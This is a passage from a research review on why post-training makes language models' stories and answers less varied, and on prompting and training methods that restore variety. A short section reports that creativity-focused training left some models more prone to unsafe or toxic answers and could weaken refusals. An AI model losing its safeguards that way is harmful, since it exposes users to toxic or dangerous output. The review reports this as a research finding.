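| Two (both previously rated 5) | 7.0 | 27 |
| All five | 8.0 | 8 |

The magazine issue as a whole improves when the first writer uses the assistant, then gets worse with each additional writer who does, because their stories repeat the first. Each writer's own story still improves, so a reader who picks one story at random is better off each time. This example treats repeats as worthless, but real ones have some value, so the real loss would be smaller. It would still fall on people who read the whole issue.

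Someone who wants a single bedtime story benefits from post-training and may never notice the loss of variety. That loss affects people who read many stories, such as editors and competition judges, researchers who use models to stand in for a population, and people whose taste is far from the default. Someone finishing a story in the style of *The New Yorker* loses more than someone writing for StoryStar. Developers may not notice these losses, because raters in preference tuning judge each answer separately.

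How much of the collective loss we can attribute to alignment depends on what we compare the aligned model with. Doshi and Hauser did not test whether a base model would have given the writers more varied ideas, and many of its ideas might have been useless. The collection is less varied but more readable than it would be with a base model. It is also less varied than what human writers produce, but the base model may never have had that variety in a usable form.

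## Asking for several answers at once: is the lost variety suppressed or removed?

If post-training only suppresses a model's variety, the right prompt should bring some of it back. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Verbalized Sampling* that a simple change to the prompt does this. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. The researchers also propose an explanation for why models become repetitive, but the evidence that the prompt works is much better.

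### A preference for familiar text

People tend to like things that are familiar or easy to process. Zhang and colleagues infer from psychological research on these tendencies that raters will prefer typical text even when it is no better than the alternative. They call this typicality bias. They measure an answer's typicality by the probability a base model assigns to it.

To test for the bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. It was, somewhat more often than not. Their fitted model predicts that an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. Two base models gave nearly the same result. In four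 other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one about 54% to 62% of the time.

But two equally correct answers can differ in quality, for example in how clear they are. Clear writing may well be more predictable, so part of the measured bias could reflect good judgement. Most of the other datasets have no separate rating for correctness, and in one of them GPT-4 did the rating. Correctness also means little for poems and stories, where the theory matters most.

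### How a slight preference produces a dominant answer

Suppose a reward model learns the raters' taste perfectly, including the bias. The reward for an answer $a$ is then

$$R(a) = Q(a) + \alpha \log \pi_0(a)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the answer's true quality, $\pi_0(a)$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. As in the Llama 2 example, the best possible result of training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the base model is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\exp(R(a)/\beta)$. Putting the biased reward into this formula gives

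$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Without bias, $\alpha$ is 0, the exponent is 1, and only quality changes the odds. Bias raises the exponent above 1, so among equally good answers, the likely ones become even more likely, as they do at a low temperature.

If two equally good stories have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the probabilities become about 0.92 and 0.08. The less typical story would need a reward about 0.2 higher than the other's to keep its original probability of 0.4.

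The bias that Zhang and colleagues measured sharpens the probabilities less than this example suggests. They measured typicality as an average per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so $\alpha$ has to be divided by the answer's length. For answers of 100 tokens, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, this lowers the exponent from 6.7 to 1.06. The effect could still be substantial. If a base model wrote two kinds of story equally often, and the tokens in one kind were typically 35% more probable, that kind's share would rise from 50% to about 85%.

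In this theory, training erases nothing, because less typical answers always keep some probability. But with an exponent of 6, an answer that was a tenth as likely as the most likely one becomes a millionth as likely, and someone who sampled a few hundred answers would probably never see it. The formula also describes an ideal end point, whereas real training changes weights that the model uses for many things, and could damage an ability in ways the formula can't represent.

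### Does the timing fit?

Zhang and colleagues' own results show that most of the loss of variety came before preference tuning, yet typicality bias enters through preference data and so should have its effect during that stage. They asked the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models for poems and measured variety of meaning, which fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after DPO. About 71% of the fall therefore came before DPO, the stage that trains the model on ranked answers.

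Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found the same timing with a different measure. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, write very short stories, and used the other family's base model to measure how surprising each token was. After imitation, OLMo 2's stories were 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 25% less. DPO did not reduce surprise further. Raters' preferences could still have contributed if developers chose the imitation examples for their typicality.

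Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether training makes models favour predictable stories when they act as judges. Training raised the models' preference for the more predictable of two stories by less than one percentage point, although the data cannot rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs. The judges were neither human raters nor reward models, so the result does not refute typicality bias, but it shows that a model can write more predictably without favouring predictable writing much more.

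Some repeated answers fit the theory better than others. Comparing time to a river is common in human writing, and Fortier and colleagues' base model already favoured it. Lighthouse keepers called Elias are rare in human fiction, so a preference for typical text does not obviously explain them. It could only if the base model already favoured lighthouses when asked for a story.

### Five answers and their probabilities

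Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask the model for five possible responses, each with a numerical probability. The user can ask for responses from the whole range or only for unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever the user requests. If the user asks for five jokes instead of one, the most typical response is a list of five jokes rather than the single most typical joke. Zhang and colleagues prove that a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's whole distribution. But the proof assumes that the model lists every possible answer with the right probability, so it shows only that recovery is possible in principle.

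In one example from the paper, a model wrote stories from the opening words "Without a goodbye". When it wrote one story at a time, it began three of them with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, the stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on poems and stories and ten on jokes, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table shows the averages of their scores for individual models. "List" means asking for five answers without probabilities. Variety is the average difference in meaning between answers, in percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the quality.

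| Task | Variety: one answer | Variety: list | Variety: with probabilities | Quality: one answer | Quality: list | Quality: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Variety rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its original level. Average quality hardly changed for poems and jokes, but it fell by about three points for stories, and seven of the nine models wrote worse stories. GPT-4.1 mini's story quality dropped from 50.1 to 43.4. Most of the loss in story quality seems avoidable. When Zhang and colleagues asked for further batches in the same conversation, average variety in stories reached 36.0 and quality was 59.0, close to its original level.

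The paper also reports that the method improved human ratings of variety by 25.7%. People rated how different pairs of poems were on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average rose from 1.90 to 2.39. They were not asked to rate the poems' quality.

Asking for several answers at once barely reduced safety. On 353 harmful requests, six models refused 98.2% of the time with ordinary prompts and 97.5% with the new one. This is evidence that a model can regain variety in its stories while keeping nearly all of its training to refuse.

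### Do larger models gain more?

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. They compared two pairs, GPT-4.1 with its mini version and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the trend appears only in poems. With the standard prompt, the smaller model in each pair gained slightly more variety in stories and jokes. Even in poems, GPT-4.1 mini gained more than GPT-4.1.

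Later results don't support a simple trend either. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used the multi-turn version of the method to write varied test cases for AI agents that operate computers. The method produced more variety than separate requests did, but the gain was smallest for GPT-5.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 models for as many valid answers as possible to each prompt. They scored each model by adding up the quality scores of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest total that the same number of answers could have earned. On prompts from real conversations, the best single model was a version of OLMo 2 with only 1 billion parameters. It scored 23.8% by giving many different answers of fairly low quality. Choosing the best model for each prompt would have raised the score to 33.0%. No model was best for every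 prompt, so answers that one model fails to produce may be easy to get from another.

### Is it the list or the probabilities?

In Zhang and colleagues' results, a plain list produced 66% of the gain in variety for poems, 59% for stories and 85% for jokes. In human ratings, a list did nearly as well as the full method for jokes, but for stories it scored 2.76, barely above the 2.74 for separate requests and below the full method's 3.06. Liu and colleagues also found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time.

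With the new prompt, Tülu 3 at the end of its DPO stage had about 67% of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24% for separate requests. These percentages compare only amounts of variety. They don't show that the model had recovered two thirds of the poems the base model would have written, or that those poems were worth recovering.

A list can also create variety in a way that a base model does not. When a model writes the fourth joke in a list, its context already contains the first three, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate samples from a base model can't avoid repeats this way. Zhang and colleagues asked for rolls of a six-sided die in groups of five and measured how far the results were from even, where 0 is perfectly even. Separate requests scored 0.926, a plain list 0.058 and the full method 0.027. But a model that gave the same five different numbers every time, and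 never rolled a six, would still score only about 0.18. Much of the improvement could therefore come from avoiding repeats within a group, as West and Potts's models did when they gave ten numbers at once.

The best evidence that the probabilities add something to a plain list comes from a question about US states. Zhang and colleagues compared models' answers with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text, a stand-in for the training data. For GPT-4.1, the mismatch was about 0.13 with stated probabilities, 0.44 with a plain list (which treats all states alike), and 14.9 with separate requests. Claude 4 Sonnet's results were similar.

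However, a model can list all fifty states, but not all possible poems. A model may also be able to report that California is mentioned more often than Wyoming even if it has lost the base model's tendency to name California more often. Other work confirms that describing variety and producing it are different abilities. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models with people on nine tasks and found that models tended to describe the distribution of people's answers more accurately than they reproduced it when sampled repeatedly.

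### Many views in one reply

Comparing separate answers may miss some of a tuned model's variety because the model has put it all into one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains much of the apparent loss.

Versions of Llama 2 answered 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended questions from sources such as internet forums. Each model answered every question five times. On the disputed questions, the vocabulary overlap between a model's answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. This looks like a loss of variety, but the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, and an AI judge rated them far more helpful, at 4.78 out of 5 against 2.21.

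The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Five readers might therefore get different opinions from the base model but would get much the same summary of the debate from the chat model. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, which spreads views over many answers, to Overton pluralism, which puts the range of reasonable views into each answer.

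They then looked for useful content that the chat model had left out. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered each of five base model answers, and how helpful each base model answer was. When the chat answer left out much of a base model answer, that base model answer was usually unhelpful.

The argument works well for information. Someone who asks how to manage their time better loses nothing by getting five good suggestions in one answer. It works less well for opinions, because a summary of both sides does not show how many people hold each view, which a researcher simulating a survey needs to know. The ratings could also hide a loss if GPT-4 rated an unusual but valuable view as unhelpful.

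Putting several alternatives into one answer hardly works for fiction. A reply can contain five arguments, but a story with five incompatible endings is usually a bad story. When a user asks for one poem, the model has to leave out the alternatives. Asking for five poems gives it room to include them, which may be the simplest explanation of Zhang and colleagues' results.

Lake and colleagues also tried to make a base model answer like a tuned one. They gave it sample questions with the tuned model's answers, and hints about the words in the target answer. The base model's answers became as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's were to each other. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment selects useful behaviour the base model already has and does not extend it. The hints weaken this conclusion because they supply part of the answer. The conclusion also covers only assistant-like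 answers from small models, so it does not conflict with evidence that longer reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning.

### What a successful prompt proves, and what a failed one does not

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so anything a tuned model does in response to a prompt was already within its abilities. Lake and colleagues make the more careful claim that it is reasonable to say a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. Requiring consistency rules out lucky results. The prompt also has to leave the creative work to the model. If a user asks for a story about a DJ who collapses mid-song, for example, the user has supplied the idea.

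Zhang and colleagues' prompt meets both conditions, because it contains no story ideas and works across many models. It shows that these models can produce much more variety than they do when each answer is requested separately. Sampling one answer at a time, as Mohammadi did, therefore cannot establish that a tuned model is "incapable" of variety.

The prompt's success doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss. Asking for five different jokes would produce more variety whether the model had become repetitive because of its raters, the examples it was trained to imitate or its chat format. The prompt's success also doesn't show that the answers are original. When asked for jokes about drinking, one model gave the same pun about atoms five times. The new prompt produced five different jokes, but one was an old one about a bar that doesn't serve spirits to ghosts.

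D K and Hatzel found that two other simple methods, raising the temperature and negative prompting (usually telling a model what to avoid), did little to make a model's plots more varied. They measured variety with an automatic judge that agreed with human annotators only 77% of the time, so it could have missed a small improvement. Raising the temperature is also a poor way to recover a plot that has become very unlikely. If a model chooses between two plots in a single token and gives one a probability of 99%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 reduces that only to about 96%. Asking for several plots at once can still produce the other one.

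Failures like these cannot prove that an ability is gone, but they are stronger evidence if researchers have tried many different methods, if those methods work on other tasks, and if the base model succeeds under comparable conditions. The failure to recover the remaining third of Tülu's lost variety does not meet these conditions. That third may be gone, it may need a better prompt, or it may have been nonsense that is not worth recovering.

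*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) changed the weights of tuned models from three families, replacing some layers (the network's successive stages of calculation) with the corresponding layers from before post-training. On questions with many correct answers, the mixed models were still highly accurate and gave more varied answers than the tuned models did with the same list-and-probabilities prompt. So in all three families, the prompt had not recovered all the useful variety that remained.

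Restoring layers cannot show whether that variety is missing from the tuned models or only harder to reach. Karouzos and colleagues similarly conclude that the loss of variety lies in a model's weights, not in the format in which it writes out its reasoning. But a strong preference for one answer is also stored in the weights, so a loss located there can still be suppression.

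## Changing what training rewards: models tuned on books or for originality

Researchers can use further training, but not a new prompt, to test whether post-training has to narrow a model's output or does so only because of the examples and rewards developers usually choose. They have tried training models on literary books, rewarding answers that differ from the rest, and teaching a tuned model to write partly like its base model.

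### Imitating acclaimed authors

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers compete against three language models. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of American master's programmes in creative writing. For each of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Alice Munro and Han Kang, three writers each wrote an excerpt of 200 to 450 words in the author's style. The writers were given 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage, whose content they had to retell. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

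GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summary back into the author's text. They left out from the training data the passage that the model would later have to retell.

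The same 28 writers then judged the excerpts, though never their own work, alongside 131 college-educated lay readers from the US and the UK. Each judge saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content, without being told which was which. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and each group's verdict was its majority vote. The table shows how often the AI excerpt won, over 150 pairs for the prompted models and 90 for the fine-tuned one.

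| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers | Better written | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers | Closer to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The first column of results pools three models, so it isn't quite the right baseline. When prompted, GPT-4o alone won only 12% of the trained writers' judgements of quality, which makes the effect of fine-tuning even larger. The final 62.2% is less certain than the improvement. It represents 56 of 90 pairs, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. There are also three pairs per author, so the pairs are not fully independent. The evidence that the fine-tuned model was better at matching style is much stronger.

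The contest was uneven in that fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompt contained, while the writers had only the 20 samples and whatever they remembered of the author. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also acknowledge that their writers may not be especially good mimics.

### What trained and lay readers reward

The two groups of judges gave different kinds of reasons. Lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences are famously long. The trained writers discussed the narrator's perspective, specific images and syntax, and they objected to overexplaining. Judges working independently often picked out the same flaw.

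The writers also agreed with each other more than the lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the writers scored 0.41 to 0.67 and the lay readers 0.07 to 0.22. A majority vote among lay readers is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them likes. Lay readers preferred the AI writing in 56% of 150 pairs, which is within the range of chance, though Chakrabarty and Dhillon's summary describes the preference as consistent. A larger companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), provides better evidence. Its 516 general readers favoured prompted models on quality, choosing the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

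Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning won over the trained writers by removing clichés, awkward phrases and overly ornate language. Lay readers barely penalised those habits, so a reward model trained on their choices would do little to discourage them. Some of the dullness that people attribute to alignment may therefore come from the choice of raters.

### Is good imitation creative?

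The task left the writers and models little to invent. Both Marilynne Robinson imitations that Chakrabarty and Dhillon print include a longed-for berry, a companion called Sylvie who vanishes into the woods, a statue of a woman contrasted with Lot's wife, and orphaned children who gather around the statue. All of this came from the summary. The excerpts differ in their sentences. The fine-tuned model wrote that Sylvie's absence was "so full of longing it became a presence of its own", a line that one trained judge singled out for praise.

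Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that the task still requires originality, because nobody can specify in a prompt the choices of word, syntax and framing that make such prose effective. This fits what Boden calls exploratory creativity. But half of the contest rewarded closeness to an existing author. A writer who developed the summary in a way Robinson never would have might have produced the most original excerpt and lost on style. A forger who paints a convincing new Vermeer shows great skill, but most of the picture's originality comes from Vermeer.

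The excerpts were not copies of the passages they retold. Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured the longest sequence of words each AI excerpt shared with the original passage in the same order, allowing gaps. The overlap scores were about 0.16 to 0.23. This check does not cover the author's other books, which the model had trained on. Searching those books for matching phrases, as Lu and colleagues did with the web, would be a better test of originality.

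Many writers also learn by imitation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention Benjamin Nugent, who spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. They think the slowness matters because a writer who absorbs an influence over years also filters it and develops their own voice. Fine-tuning on 20 novels takes three or four hours. The experiment shows that a model can acquire a voice this way, but not that it can then develop its own.

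Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers about their choices. One worried about having gone for "the easier as opposed to the more unique". Several responded to the results by saying that the value of writing lies in the process, the intention behind it and the experience of doing it. A sceptic could say they changed their criteria after seeing the results. But we would also expect this response from people who had always valued both the product and the process, and had never had to judge one without the other.

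GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's post-training, yet trained writers liked its prose far more after it was trained further on books. The earlier post-training had therefore not left it unable to learn to write well. But this doesn't show that alignment had suppressed anything, because the books may have taught the model something new instead of releasing an ability it already had.

A model tuned on one author also has only one voice. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a method that adds a range of creative writing at an earlier point. It trains the base model further on these texts, which gives new weights $\hat\theta_{\text{base}}$, and then adds back the change that post-training had originally made:

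$$\theta = \hat\theta_{\text{base}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{inst}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{inst}}$ and $\theta_{\text{base}}$ are the weights of the original tuned and base models, and $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the post-training to restore. The method assumes that developers can train a model to write and to follow instructions separately, then combine the changes.

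### Choosing rare answers that are also good

Other researchers keep preference tuning but change what it rewards. For each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduces the loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $\pi$ is the current probability, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Nothing in it depends on whether the preferred answer resembles a hundred others.

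*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but changes which pairs go into it. The usual method samples many answers, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. The paper's method, DivPO, sets a margin instead. With a margin of 30% and scores from 0 to 10, any answer scoring 7 or more can be preferred, and any answer scoring 3 or less can be rejected. DivPO then prefers the most unusual of the good answers and rejects the most typical of the bad ones. If a familiar lighthouse story scores 10 and an unusual story about a beekeeper scores 7.5, standard DPO prefers the lighthouse story, while DivPO prefers the beekeeper story. This should also counteract typicality bias, because a slightly higher score doesn't help a common answer get chosen.

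DivPO worked best on a task where any correctly formatted answer counted as good, so unusual answers carried no penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before this training, the model named more than 10% of them Astrid. When both methods sampled fresh answers during training, the number of different names, cities or occupations averaged 8.5% of the number of valid answers after standard DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. In their summary, the researchers call this a 45.6% increase, but it is a rise of 45.6 percentage points, or more than sixfold.

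The summary also reports a 74.6% increase in "story diversity". This figure comes from a task in which the model only listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Compared with standard DPO, quality fell by 6.4%. For full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave these word lists to the original Llama model and had it write a paragraph from each. The gains were much smaller:

| Source of the five words | Different words in the stories | Quality score |
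|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 766 | 0.161 |
| Standard DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, 10% margin | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, 30% margin | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, 50% margin | 921 | 0.153 |

At a margin of 30%, the stories scored about 2% lower for quality than stories from standard DPO and contained 15% more distinct words, though a larger vocabulary does not guarantee more varied plots.

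### Weighting by difference, novelty and surprise

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used all the pairs but weighted some more heavily. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral on stories from a Reddit forum where many people respond to the same prompt and readers vote on the responses. They multiplied each pair's loss by the deviation of the preferred story, defined as its average distance from the other stories for that prompt, and scaled these weights so that the most typical story got zero.

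The best model's stories were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones and scored about as well as GPT-4o's on a reward model that predicted Reddit votes. In blind comparisons of sets of four stories, judges found the model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time. They said it contained the best story in 68% of cases, against 24% for GPT-4o. Compared with standard DPO on the same data, the model won on variety by 62% to 26%, but its lead on quality, 50% to 34%, could have been due to chance.

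The judges were five of the paper's authors, and they read summaries, so they could not assess the prose. Asking which set contains the best story also favours a model whose stories vary more in quality, as in West and Potts's poetry contest. Some of the extra variety may come from the new model ignoring the prompt. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now", GPT-4o wrote four stories about a new king, heir or manager full of self-doubt. The new model wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who meets spirits while diving. At least in summary, the last two have little to do with becoming king.

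Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend the weight to four qualities:

$$\text{weight} = \lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma$$

Here $\delta$ is deviation from other answers, $\nu$ is novelty, $\xi$ is surprise and $\gamma$ is quality, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term. Surprise is how improbable another language model finds the answer. Novelty is the absolute difference between how far apart in meaning an answer's words are and how far apart they are in other people's answers, so an unusually narrow answer also counts as novel. None of these terms compares an answer with the training data, so a rare quotation could score well on all of them.

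The preferences came from people's answers to psychological tests of creativity, which human raters had scored. The resulting models beat GPT-4o and other assistants on novelty, variety and surprise, which was likely because Ismayilzada and colleagues measured these with the same formulas they had used in training. More convincingly, their models also set a record for novelty on NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark. In a small blind test on sentence completion, the version trained with every reward except quality beat every baseline on overall creativity. Adding the quality reward made the results slightly worse.

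In both projects, much of the gain came from the data. Chung and colleagues' models were more varied than GPT-4o even with standard DPO, and the researchers suggest this was because the data had many different human stories per prompt. Ismayilzada and colleagues also outperformed the commercial models using standard DPO on their creativity ratings. That changing only the data helped suggests preference tuning does not always reduce variety to the level of the commercial models.

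### Teaching one model two ways of writing

Another approach takes variety from the base model. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first sampled ten answers per prompt from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Grouped by meaning, the base model's answers formed 8.13 groups on average and the tuned model's formed 2.58. The tuned model scored higher on quality, at 7.62 against 1.28, but this doesn't mean its answers were six times as good, because the ratio depends on where the reward scale starts.

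The method runs both models together and chooses between them word by word. In one version, the base model writes the next word whenever the probability of its most likely choice is below a set threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. In a combined version, the tuned model also handles punctuation and formatting. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text. The best version improved a joint measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing methods that leave the weights unchanged. But the method needs both models in memory, and many companies never release their base models.

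Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, trained one model to write in both ways. They used the two-model method to generate three answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts, and placed markers around the passages that came mostly from the base model. They then trained the tuned model on these texts, so it learned to insert the markers itself and write more freely between them.

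For Llama 3.1 8B, variety of meaning rose by 48% over the ordinary tuned model. Variety of plot structure rose by 49%, from 0.366 to 0.545, although the paper's introduction gives the increase as 63%. An AI judge estimated plot variety by comparing the characters and events in each pair of stories. A reward model for writing quality scored the new version higher in four of the five model families and sizes tested. However, ratings of how well the stories answered the prompt fell for all five, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A model trained with Ismayilzada and colleagues' method lost 0.9 points in the same test. These drops support the suspicion that some of the new variety comes from stories drifting off the subject.

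Human raters judged the new Llama model more creative than the old one in 70.3% of comparisons. They also rated quality, but agreed with each other less than chance would predict, so Sahu and colleagues left those ratings out. The claim that the new model maintained quality is therefore based on automatic scores.

The more varied model also improved more with further training. Sahu and colleagues gave two versions of Qwen3 8B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. On competition problems from outside the training set, the ordinary version improved from 43.2% to 43.8% and the varied one from 42.8% to 47.8%. Reinforcement learning can reward only the solutions a model tries, so losing variety early in post-training may limit which solutions the model can discover later.

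### Is the trade-off inherent?

A single clear case of further post-training making a model more original without making it worse would show that the loss of originality comes from the reward and the data, not from post-training itself. These experiments come close, but most of them increased variety or unusualness rather than originality, and most recorded some decline in quality or relevance.

Each method designed to increase variety has a setting, such as DivPO's margin, that trades quality for variety. But on the five-word lists, DivPO's output was at least as varied as that of every alternative at the same level of quality. Standard preference tuning had therefore lost variety that it could have kept without lowering quality, at least on the measures used.

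Preference tuning may not always reduce variety. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts answers as different only if they differ in a way that matters for the task. By this measure, preference tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not reduce variety and sometimes increased it. But this model had already been through Meta's post-training, so most of the loss could have happened earlier. The extra variety was also unwelcome for questions with a well-specified answer.

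*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, however, found that stories became more uniform in how their emotions rise and fall and in the kind of opening they have, even under training methods designed to preserve variety. The paper tentatively suggests that training amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. Rewarding differences in wording or overall meaning will produce them, but the model can still begin every story the same way. This fits the view that the reward is at fault, though it also means that adding one measure of variety won't fix the problem.

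### Whether safety survives

These papers focus much more on variety and quality than on safety. Wang and colleagues warn that training for variety can make a model less safe and helpful, and give this as a reason not to change the weights. Their own method doesn't avoid the risk entirely, because it generates some of the words with a base model that has no safety training, and chooses those words by probability and word type, not by whether they are harmful.

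The most direct evidence comes from Ismayilzada and colleagues, who warn that they noticed their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that did not ask for them. They did not count how often this happened. Their dataset also included tests of malevolent creativity, in which people had invented ways to do harm, so the models may have learned this from the examples rather than from the reward for originality. They write that it remains unclear how to optimise for creativity while keeping the guardrails.

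A well-trained model typically refuses dangerous requests, so a method that favours untypical answers could weaken its tendency to refuse. DivPO has some protection because an unusual answer must first score well, but only if the reward model gives harmful answers low scores.

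## Tests that could settle the disagreement, and disputes that no test can settle

Most comparisons between base and finished models change several things at once. Experiments that change one thing at a time could settle much of the disagreement, because the two sides of each dispute expect different results.

| Question | Test | One side expects | The other side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety training cause the loss? | Give copies of one base model one kind of post-training each | Training on refusals alone narrows the stories | Refusals alone change little |
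| Is the ability suppressed or removed? | Retrain the model briefly, alongside one that never had the ability | The tuned model relearns it much faster | Both need about as many examples |
| Does post-training make the work better? | Experts rate outputs without knowing their source | The tuned model wins at every standard of quality | The base model wins once the standard is high |
| Is success an ability or luck? | Set new briefs, add obstacles, and ask the model to pick its best work | Success continues without human help | Success depends on people finding the rare good outputs |
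| Can a model change the rules of a field? | Train it only on texts from before a discovery | It proposes the central idea | It restates or extends the theories of its time |

### Separating the kinds of training

To find the cause, researchers could train four versions of one base model, each on just one kind of data: refusals of dangerous requests, preference data, answers in an assistant's style, or checkable tasks. The refusal version would also need some harmless prompts, or it might learn to refuse everything. If people or another AI model wrote the answers to those prompts, that version would also learn their style, so it would be better to use the base model's own continuations.

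The kinds of training may also interact. Refusal training might have no effect on a base model's stories but narrow those of a model that already writes like an assistant. Testing every combination of the four kinds, including none, would take 16 versions of the model.

Every version should get its prompts in the same format. Assistants normally receive requests inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same requests with the template and as bare instructions. Answers to the bare instructions were more varied in 41 of 45 comparisons. Llama 3 8B Instruct's endings to one set of short stories scored 0.38 for variety without the template and 0.19 with it. These scores don't measure how good the endings were.

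Many comparisons ignore this. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares four training stages of OLMo 2, but the base model received plain prompts and the later versions received the template. If we also give the tuned model plain prompts, we can divide the apparent loss of variety $V$ into two parts:

$$V_{\text{base, plain}} - V_{\text{tuned, chat}} = (V_{\text{base, plain}} - V_{\text{tuned, plain}}) + (V_{\text{tuned, plain}} - V_{\text{tuned, chat}})$$

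Suppose the base model scores 0.60, and the tuned model scores 0.40 with plain prompts and 0.30 with the template. A third of the loss then disappears when the user drops the template. That third is still an effect of post-training, because the model learned how to respond to the template during post-training. Anyone who controls the format can easily reverse it, but people using an ordinary chatbot usually don't control the format.

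Karouzos and colleagues have done part of this experiment. Among their models trained only on checkable tasks, the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%, so even the choice of checkable task matters. But none of their models was trained only to refuse, so the results can't isolate the effect of safety training.

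### Bringing an ability back

To find out whether an ability is suppressed or removed, researchers could try progressively stronger methods of drawing it out, first improving the prompts, then taking more samples with different settings, and finally retraining the model on a few examples.

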